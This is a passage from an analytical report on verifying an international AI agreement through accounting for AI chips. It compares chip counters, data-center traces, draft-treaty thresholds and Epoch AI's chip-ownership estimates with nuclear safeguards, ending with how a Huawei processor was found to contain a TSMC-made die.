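Drewes and colleagues needed favourable conditions. They had to know which route carried which piece of data, and the data had to stay unchanged for many hours. The imprint also faded. When they reversed the values in the laboratory, routes that had held a 1 returned to normal within 30 to 50 hours, while those that had held a 0 took more than 200.

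Training a model on a GPU meets none of these conditions. The wires in the GPU's arithmetic circuits carry new numbers more than a billion times a second, and the model's parameters change at every step. Any wear reflects an average over everything the chip has done. An analyst might infer from it that the chip had been used heavily, but could not recover the model, the purpose of the run or the number of operations.

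### Counters kept by the chip

Nvidia's chips also keep a digital record of their use. Each board has a small permanent store, the InfoROM. According to the manual for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's management program, the InfoROM records the total time the driver software has been active. Other counters record memory errors over the life of the chip. The program can reset these error counts on older chips but not on Ampere, the generation introduced in 2020, or anything newer. The board also has a unique electronic serial number that matches the one printed on it.

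Memory repairs also leave a trace. The hardware can replace worn-out parts of a chip's main memory with spare rows up to 512 times, and Nvidia's *Row Remapping* describes these changes as lasting for the life of the GPU. According to Nvidia's *User Visible Statistics*, the chip records each replacement in the InfoROM.

If a state declared that a batch of chips had never left storage, and inspectors found 720 hours of running time on each, the inspectors would have caught a false declaration. The counters are much less useful for chips with a legitimate history of use. Running time includes hours when the driver was active but the chip was idle. Errors and repairs occur partly by chance, so a low count of them does not show that a chip has done little work.

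Nvidia designed the counters to help customers maintain their equipment, and the counts can be wrong. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes H100s that reported 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 corrected errors, the largest number that 64 bits can hold. A driver update fixed the mistake. Preventing the standard program from resetting the counters is also a modest defence against a state that can open the board and alter the stored counts directly.

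GPUs have an optional accounting mode that records statistics for each program, which is the closest thing to a list of what a GPU has run. An administrator has to turn it on and can clear it at any time, and new entries eventually overwrite old ones. A dishonest operator would leave the mode off, so the records would only help honest operators answer questions.

### Comparison with an emptied centrifuge hall

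The five tests for a persistent signature give different results for each of these traces. The last row shows how nuclear dust performs.

| Trace | Unavoidable | Points to the activity | Stays when equipment leaves | Lasts after shutdown | Hard to remove or forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and power draw | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cooling plant, substation, pipework | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
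| Coolant and refrigerant | No | No | Possibly | Possibly | Partly |
| Utility records | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Discarded chips | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stored data | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Transistor wear | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Chip counters | Mostly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Uranium or plutonium particles | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

An emptied centrifuge hall looks much like an emptied data center. Both have heavy electrical equipment, pipework and marks on the floor where rows of machines stood, but their dust differs. Inspectors could still find enriched uranium at Kalaye Electric after Iran had removed the machines and renovated the building. A computation moves electric charge inside a sealed package. It does not change isotopes or release any material, and its product is information, which leaves through a cable or on a disk. Dust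 from an emptied AI data center would therefore resemble dust from any other computer room.

The reactor at Dair Alzour is a closer parallel, because the IAEA had to identify it mostly from evidence other than particles. Inspectors at an emptied data center would also have to rely on other evidence, such as old satellite images, power bills and the size of the cooling plant. Their task would be harder, because a large, well-cooled computer hall has many more innocent explanations than a nuclear reactor does.

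The timing of an inspection therefore matters much more for AI than for nuclear material. Suppose, as with the undeclared nuclear sites, that inspectors have a 60 percent chance of learning about the right building. If they arrive while the cluster is running and have a 95 percent chance of recognising it, finding nothing would reduce a 10 percent suspicion to about 4.6 percent. If they arrive after the chips have gone, with the same intelligence and right of entry but only a 10 percent chance of recognising what was there, finding nothing would reduce the suspicion only to about 9.5 percent.

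A forbidden training run could be over in a month, while the IAEA waited nine months after the bombing to sample Dair Alzour and about 16 years to sample Marj as-Sultan. An AI inspectorate that arrived that late would find its best remaining evidence in the chips, wherever the owner had taken them. To trace them, it would need to know how many the owner had and be able to recognise them, which requires controls that begin long before the cluster starts running.

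## A draft treaty that controls chips as if they were plutonium

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose controls of this kind. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. They wrote the full text of an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and limit the training of new models. They accept that governments lacked the political will for it in 2025.

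The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have broken the limit. Developers have already published many models of this size, and nobody can recall them, so the draft also caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP.

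### Which chips a state must declare

The coalition would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their rule covers any set of chips that could train or run AI models and has more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. They call this a "covered chip cluster". Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links (more than 25 gigabits a second in total), or work together on a job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would be enough. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

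Each state would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and send the coalition's technical body a register. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Having fewer sites would make it easier for the coalition to watch the chips, and to disable them if a state broke the agreement.

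Inspectors would also follow new chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared cluster. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few companies can make these chips and their key components. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a lithography machine that is critical to producing them, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that goes into the same package. China's emerging supply chain is an exception. Member states could trade chips fairly freely, but sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. The rule for machines is stricter because a factory can keep producing new chips long after its owner has left the agreement, while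 a chip is useful for only a few years.

These rules would provide all four terms of a material balance. The register gives the opening and closing inventories, production monitoring and incoming transfers give the additions, and outgoing transfers and certified destruction give the removals. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because they come in whole units and don't stick in pipes. A correct account should therefore balance exactly, provided the opening figure is right.

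The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, has another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It sets the same threshold and deadlines but gives control to a new international agency with a 15-member council. A note in the draft says that 16 chips is twice the number the book called clearly safe. Scher and colleagues also say the limit might have to come down to eight.

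### Why 16

At 40 percent use, H100s need 2.5 billion chip-seconds to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about 29,000 days of work for one chip. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent use and a less precise number format in which an H100 works twice as fast, so their runs finish 2.5 times as fast. The table's last column gives their view of how hard it would be to find a cluster of each size.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 40% use | Time on Scher and colleagues' assumptions | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
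|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 290 days | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |

The smallest clusters are the hardest to find, but they would have to stay hidden for years to complete a forbidden run. The rule is weakest at around 1,000 chips, because a cluster of that size could finish within a month and its cooling equipment would look like that of a hospital or supermarket. Scher and colleagues may also be too confident about 10,000 chips, since Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that a search could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of that size.

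A state could also spread its chips over many small sites. Ten sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months at 40 percent use, if the chips could work together efficiently over long distances. Under the draft, the ten sites would count as one covered cluster, but an inspector who visited any one site would see only a legal number of chips. The draft therefore also restricts research into training methods that work across scattered sites.

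The threshold would not stay safe for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so the size of cluster that inspectors must watch would fall at the same rate. After one year, about five H100s could do what 16 can do now, and after two and a half years, a single H100 could. Better designs can also reduce the plutonium a bomb needs, but only down to a physical minimum. To keep the chip threshold steady, the coalition would have to restrict research on algorithms, which is harder to observe than hardware.

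### Hazard in the material and hazard in the use

Plutonium is intrinsically hazardous. A significant quantity, 8 kg, may be enough for a weapon, regardless of who holds it or why they say they have it. The holder would still have to build the weapon, but would already have the hardest ingredient to get.

A chip's hazard depends on what it runs, how many other chips it works with, and for how long. Over 90 days, the hypothetical data center's 10,000 H100s, at 10^15 operations a second each and 40 percent use, would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 30 times the draft's limit and more than the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. But the owner could have spent the same 90 days modelling the weather, and the chips' serial numbers would be the same either way. Ansari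 (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

Finding a chip does not prove that it was used to train a model, and even if inspectors knew that it was, they would not know whether the model was dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their draft treaty limits the amount of computation.

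### Objections to the nuclear model

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that AI policy should not follow the nuclear example at all. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear fission is in weapons. AI also has no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. They also point out that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

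The point about supply is strongest against a policy of denying chips to a rival. The draft lets member states buy and own chips as long as inspectors can monitor them, although smuggled chips would still be missing from the register. The point about gradual value is harder to answer. If no specific amount of computation turns a model into a weapon, an AI agreement has no natural equivalent of a significant quantity. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, but they think the end point is binary because they expect that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they considered the concept ambiguous and unproven. The two sides disagree about the nuclear comparison partly because they disagree about what AI will become.

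Klyman and Piliero accept in *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) that AI and nuclear technology both need scarce physical inputs, but they object that AI lacks nuclear technology's clear line between peaceful and military use. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, but an AI system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

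*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also describes civilian and military AI as identical technologies, and concludes that nobody could verify a ban on the military kind alone. Scher and colleagues avoid that problem by limiting everyone's training, whatever its purpose. Their rule would also restrict harmless projects, so the technical body would have to grant exemptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

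Another difference is that seizing 8 kg of plutonium deprives its owner of the material, while seizing the chips that trained a model may leave the owner with copies of the model. Sastry and colleagues note that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of a trained model, which lets other people skip the expensive training. Published information about bomb design has done much less damage, because a bomb maker still needs fissile material.

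### Nuclear technology is dual-use too

Klyman and Piliero distinguish too sharply between peaceful and military nuclear technology. Some countries extract plutonium for civilian fuel, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium. Ordinary reactor fuel is also closer to weapon material than its enrichment level suggests. Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 193 separative work units (SWU), assuming tails of 0.3 percent. About 147 of those SWU go into raising the uranium to 4.5 percent, a typical level for power stations, if the plant reuses the natural-grade leftovers from the second step. A state with enough civilian fuel has already done about three quarters of the enrichment work, and it can do the rest with the same kind of centrifuge.

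This suggests that chips are more like centrifuges than plutonium. Sastry and colleagues also compare chips to centrifuges, data centers to enrichment plants, and data to uranium. The hazard of a centrifuge, like that of a chip, depends on how it is used, and the IAEA has inspected enrichment plants for decades. But inspectors at a data center have no isotopes to measure, and Sastry and colleagues add that enriched uranium has fewer possible uses than a capable model.

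A better argument for treating chips as dangerous is that their owner can quickly change how they are used. Suppose a declared data center uses 10,000 H100s to answer customers' questions, which the draft allows. If the owner switched them to training, they could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in three days, while the IAEA treats anything within two years as near term. A large cluster is therefore a latent capability for training beyond the limit, even when its present work is harmless.

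The same speed makes periodic inspection inadequate. The draft requires continuous checks on how declared clusters use their chips, and requires the chips to be off whenever those checks cannot give enough assurance. It also allows the technical body to require slow connections between chips, because current training methods need much faster connections than answering questions does. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating AI chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

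Chips are also easier to single out than the other resources AI developers need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares six resources by how specialised they are and how much space they take up.

| Resource | Specialised for large-scale AI | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
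| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Only chips score well in both columns. According to Sastry and colleagues, AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so inspectors could monitor them without also monitoring phones and laptops. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that AI chips currently differ from other chips in having a large amount of fast memory and circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors could use these features to identify AI chips, but not to tell whether a chip is being put to a forbidden use.

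*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers concepts to work with, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study nuclear safeguards, but not to assume they will work for chips. The draft treaty uses the nuclear system's inventories and inspections, which suit chips well, but it cannot use isotope measurements.

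### What finding a chip proves

Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that a state has a forbidden programme, which is odds of 1 to 9. A new piece of evidence changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence with a programme / chance of it without one)

A grain of weapon-grade uranium in a state that has declared none has few possible innocent explanations, though many of the particles on Iran's imported machines did have one. If such a grain is 50 times as likely to be found when there is a secret programme as when there isn't, finding it raises a 10 percent suspicion to about 85 percent. An H100 in an unlisted building might belong to a university, a film studio or a small company. If it is only twice as likely to be found when there is a secret programme, the same suspicion rises to about 18 percent. Both ratios are illustrations, but any realistic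 ratio would be higher for the uranium than for the chip.

Inspectors can more easily prove a violation of a rule about possession. Under the draft, 17 H100s in an undeclared building are a violation even if they have only been used for weather modelling. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspectorate could verify a cap on ownership without checking how the chips are used. It would need each state's declaration and evidence that there were no large undeclared clusters. Inspectors would still have to count the chips and perhaps show that they worked together, whereas in Iran a few particles were enough to raise questions.

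Such a find would prove that the declaration was false, but not that the state had trained a forbidden model. The version from If Anyone Builds It allows governments, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb AI hardware when they have credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. A cabinet asked to approve an airstrike would want to know what the chips had been doing, which it could not learn from the number of chips.

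The same version would make it harder to empty a site before inspectors arrived. A state would have to give access within 24 hours of a challenge, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles as they left. Crews might still clear the hypothetical data center in time, but they would have to get the servers past the search. Inspectors could make up to 20 challenges a year in each country, and each would require credible information about a particular site.

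*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes the IAEA's strength to things inspectors can physically check, such as centrifuges, isotope ratios and traces of fissile material, and finds no equivalent for AI capabilities. Inspectors could at least count chips as they count centrifuges. After studying the nuclear record, Baker concluded more optimistically that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear arms control if they prepared for it. Those preparations include secure ways to check the hardware inspectors can reach. To find out whether a state has other hardware, inspectors would first need to know how many chips it ought to have.

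## Counting the world's AI chips

No inspectorate keeps that count. The nearest public substitute comes from Epoch AI, the institute that maps large data centers, which also estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold and which companies own them. Epoch AI collects these figures to study the progress of AI, but an inspector could arrange them like the uranium balance from South Africa:

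chips not located = chips made − chips destroyed − chips located

Koopmanschap and Barten made a rough version of this calculation. They report that companies have produced 20.2 million AI chips and that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese customers hold 1.12 million, and a mix of smaller and unknown owners hold 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips, which they treat as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

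They call the unit a chip, but their figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total is about 20 million. The number of physical chips is different. For example, the roughly 1.25 million AI processors that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 have the combined computing capacity of about 710,000 H100s.

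### From revenue to chips

Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the numbers for five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) whose chips account for most of the world's AI computing capacity. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how the method varies with what each company discloses.

For AMD, they divide revenue by price. AMD said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and its main model sold for between $10,000 and $15,000. If AMD had sold only that model, $5 billion would mean 500,000 chips at the lower price and about 330,000 at the higher one.

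Epoch AI uses the same approach for Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing capacity. It starts from Nvidia's data center revenue, subtracts networking equipment, divides the rest among chip models, and uses each model's price to estimate how many were sold. It checks the results against some totals Nvidia has disclosed. Nvidia reported that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell. Epoch AI has more confidence in its Nvidia figures than in any others.

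Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2024 financial year and said that 65 to 70 percent of such revenue comes from custom processors, which comes to $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The researchers estimate Google's share of that sum and divide it by a price per TPU, which they calculate from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin.

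The estimate for Amazon starts from two data centers that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. They hold about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, according to satellite images and Amazon's statements. The researchers judge from Amazon's comments on revenue growth and other evidence that this is about half of all Trainium2 chips, so they put the total at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Epoch AI has the least confidence in this estimate. The estimate is also of little use for finding hidden chips, because the researchers calculated the number of chips made from the number they had located.

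For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts, whose estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI uses 800,000.

Epoch AI runs Monte Carlo simulations to combine uncertain inputs. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI reports the middle result and the range that contains 90 percent of them. Most of these ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so an estimate of 1 million chips would have a range of about 670,000 to 1.5 million. The world total should be proportionately more certain, since an overestimate for one company may offset an underestimate for another, but a mistake in the prices used for Nvidia's chips would still affect most of the total.

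### Counting the parts

An inspector could also count the components that go into AI chips, much as the inspectors in South Africa compared enriched uranium with the feed needed to make it. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers three of them and the share of world capacity that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in 2024 and 2025. The first is the silicon wafers on which TSMC makes the most advanced processors. The second is TSMC's advanced packaging, known as CoWoS, which joins processors and memory on a single base. The third is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor.

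Suppose the memory makers shipped enough stacks for 11 million AI chips, but the chip designers reported selling only 10 million. Someone would have to explain where the other stacks went. This check works only if the inspector uses the component makers' own shipment figures. If the inspector instead estimated shipments by multiplying known chip sales by the number of parts in each chip, the estimate would always match the sales figures, even if those figures left out some chips.

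Component counts also have errors. About 60 processors the size of an H100 fit on one wafer, and some will be defective. If 80 percent work, a million good processors need about 20,800 wafers. If 85 percent actually work, the same wafers yield about 1,062,000. An error of five percentage points in the success rate could conceal 62,000 processors, enough for six clusters of 10,000. The success rate is a source of uncertainty here, as the poorly measured tails were in South Africa's uranium balance.

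Packaging forecasts have already missed by more than that. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that Amazon would receive 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. The current estimate by You and colleagues is about 2 million. Amazon may have obtained more packaging capacity during the year, which an inspector inside the packaging plant would have seen.

### An owner is not an address

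The 15.7 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's calculation closely matches the holdings of seven American companies. Five are the "hyperscalers", which operate the largest data center fleets: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI puts the combined share of these five at 71 percent at the end of 2025. The other two are CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and xAI, an AI developer now owned by SpaceX.

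| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 million | Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates, the hyperscalers' own chip programmes |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | Its filings on chip numbers and power capacity |
| xAI | 0.55 million | Estimated capacity of its two sites in Memphis |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 million | Sales of Nvidia's China-market chips, analysts' estimates for Huawei |
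| Everyone else | 3.36 million | What remains of the total |

Only the figures for CoreWeave and xAI resemble an inventory. For the hyperscalers, Epoch AI mostly divides the estimated number of chips sold among the buyers. Nvidia has said, for instance, that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and analysts have estimated how much of that comes from each company.

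A material balance is useful only when someone measures the two sides separately. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million, and it assigns all of them to Google. If the true number were half a million higher, the totals for chips made and chips traced to an owner would both rise by the same amount, and the remainder would not change. In South Africa, where inspectors had separate figures for the two sides, a similar error would have produced a discrepancy. The remainder of 4.5 million therefore represents chips whose owners Epoch AI has not named, not a measured shortage.

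Much of that category has an ordinary explanation. Epoch AI lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. The category also includes projects promoted by governments outside the United States. These projects made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. These examples support Koopmanschap and Barten's view that researchers could trace most of the 4.5 million, but their final figure of a million is a judgment for which they give no calculation.

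Tracing a chip to an owner also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI's ownership data do not record which country a chip is in, and a company that openly owns a million chips could run 10,000 of them in an unlisted warehouse. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI's map of data centers covered only 15 percent of the world's capacity. If they had counted chips as located only when their address was known, the remainder in their calculation would have been about 17 million instead of 4.5 million.

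Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Google owns the chips that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives only a wide range for the laboratory's share, between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The rest of Google's capacity went to cloud customers and to products such as search and advertising.

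Estimates for China vary with what the researchers count. The 1.12 million in the table covers official purchases and Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) because it adds smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a third approach, based on customs records, which puts about 10 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 in China and 72 percent in the United States. An agreement would have to settle whether a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts towards Malaysia's total or China's.

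These totals also go out of date quickly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents of December 2025 would have become about 40 million by the end of September 2026. Epoch AI's map has also grown, and covered an estimated 44 percent of world capacity by mid-September, according to its *AI data centers*. On these rough figures, more than 20 million H100-equivalents are missing from the map, which is more than the whole world had at the end of 2025.

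### The chip balance beside the nuclear one

Chips suit this kind of accounting because they do not appear or vanish between the factory and the scrapyard, nearly all the advanced ones pass through a few plants, and an inspector with access to every data center could in principle count them exactly. The difficulties come from the records and affect every term of the balance.

The IAEA starts with a state's initial inventory and checks it. Epoch AI counts chips from 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, and treats everything earlier as zero. This is sensible for studying AI progress, because sales have grown so fast that recent chips dominate the total. The omission would worry an inspector more, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s is only 0.05% of a total of 20 million. A stock of old chips too small to affect the total could still be large enough to hide several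 clusters.

**Additions.** Epoch AI counts a chip as sold when the designer books the revenue, often on delivery to a company that assembles servers. The chip may reach its final owner weeks or months later. The ownership figures also leave out Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Inspectors could narrow these gaps by comparing the sender's records with the receiver's, which they could not do for South Africa's uranium imports. Juniewicz made such a comparison with customs data in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

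**Removals.** Epoch AI does not deduct chips that have failed or been thrown away, because it expects the effect on the total to be small. But even a small effect could obscure a hidden cluster. If owners had scrapped 3 percent of a stock of 20 million, 600,000 chips would be missing for innocent reasons, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 would account for only one missing chip in 61. A state could also claim to have scrapped chips that it had kept. Nuclear accounting requires waste to be measured, which is why inspectors spent years on the drums at Pelindaba.

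Inspectors check the **closing stock** of nuclear material by visiting the store and measuring what is there. Nobody has done this for AI chips, and tracing chips to an owner is a weak substitute.

Chips are also a less stable unit of account than uranium. A kilogram of uranium-235 will be just as useful for a weapon in ten years, but each generation of chips does more work than the last. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Google's TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. At 2.5 H100s per TPU and about 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100, a missing million H100-equivalents could be 400,000 of these TPUs or 1.5 million Trainium2 chips.

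The conversion also depends on the task. Epoch AI compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform each second. By that measure, world capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. But Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found much faster growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. An inspectorate would do better to record each chip's model and serial number, then convert to computing power using whatever measure the agreement specified.

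### What a million missing chips could do

A million H100-equivalents could form ten clusters of 100,000, a hundred clusters of 10,000, or 62,500 clusters of 16, the largest size that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave uncontrolled. One cluster of 10,000 could exceed the draft's limit on a training run within days, so a state would need only 1 percent of the missing million to break the agreement.

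A single site holding all million chips would be about as large as the biggest AI data center that Epoch AI has mapped, the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and uses close to a gigawatt. A government would struggle to hide a site that size. Ten sites of 100,000 chips, each using roughly 100 MW, would still be difficult to hide, but a hundred sites of 10,000 could fit in old warehouses.

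Splitting the chips among many sites can make the state more likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors have a 5 percent chance of finding each of a hundred sites, and finding one gives no clue to the others. The chance that they miss all hundred is about 0.6 percent (0.95^100). They would almost certainly learn that the state was cheating, but on average they would find only five sites, and the other 95 could keep running. A state that wanted one secret training run would be safer with a single site of 10,000 chips, which inspectors would miss 95 percent of the time.

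The upper limit is most useful for ruling out a very large secret programme. If a state could have at most a million hidden H100-equivalents, it could not secretly match Google, which had five times as many at the end of 2025. However, the limit is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, so these alone could exceed it. An error of 5 percent in the 20.2 million total would also amount to a million. If the untraced share has stayed the same while the stock doubled, the limit is now 2 million.

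### A register that starts at the factory

Most of these problems come from reconstructing the accounts afterwards from public information. A register like the one in the draft treaty could prevent them for new chips, provided it began at the factory and required matching entries from the sender and the receiver for every sale or move. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements, of which seven include a register of chip locations and six include tracking of production.

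Inspectors could check such a register by choosing serial numbers at random and asking the owners to produce those chips. If 1 percent of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99^300). To detect a shortage of one chip in 2,000 with the same confidence, inspectors would need a sample of about 6,000. That is manageable even for a register of 40 million chips, because the sample size depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the total.

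Inspectors would also learn more from a discrepancy in the register than from one in a nuclear balance. When uranium accounts do not add up, inspectors know only that some number of kilograms is missing. For missing chips, they would have a list of serial numbers, each with a model, a production date and a last known holder they could question.

Inspectors could recover part of the history of chips made before the register began. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers have much better production data than outsiders do, and an inspectorate with access to their records could replace Epoch AI's estimate of chips made with something close to a count. States would then declare the chips they hold, and inspectors would cross those serial numbers off the manufacturers' lists. The remaining numbers would belong to chips that owners had scrapped, lost, resold without paperwork or hidden. Nobody kept disposal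 records at the time, so inspectors could not use the lists to tell a hidden chip from one that a recycler crushed in 2024. Many chips also went first to server assemblers and resellers, and the manufacturers' records may not show who received them next.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if an agreement tracks all new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. The older chips would also matter less over time. AI chips generally last several years, although specialists disagree about how many, and a state that could not buy replacements would have to run its hidden cluster with a shrinking supply of spares. Plutonium-239, by contrast, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so any plutonium that North Korea concealed in 1992 is still usable. The danger is greatest in the first few years of an agreement, when the old chips still work and the register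 covers only a small part of the stock. Better algorithms could prolong that period by allowing fewer surviving chips to train an equally capable model.

A register would also miss chips from any factory its inspectors did not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make the most advanced chips today, because the plants are too large and complex to hide. A known factory that makes more chips than it reports is a more immediate concern. Estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 differ by a factor of four, which shows how little outsiders can tell about production in China from public evidence.

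## Huawei's Ascend processors: what opening a chip can prove

A factory register can list every chip and still give the wrong owner. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made millions of dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip package, for the Chinese design company Sophgo. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front for Huawei, which TSMC has not been allowed to supply since 2020. The diversion was discovered because a laboratory took apart one of Huawei's products.

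### A TSMC die in a Huawei processor

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's leading alternative to Nvidia's. TSMC made the original Ascend 910, but press reports attributed the next model, the 910B, to SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* described photographs of the two dies, showing that the 910B had fewer cores. This difference was consistent with a change of manufacturer, but it does not identify the factory, because the designer chooses the layout.

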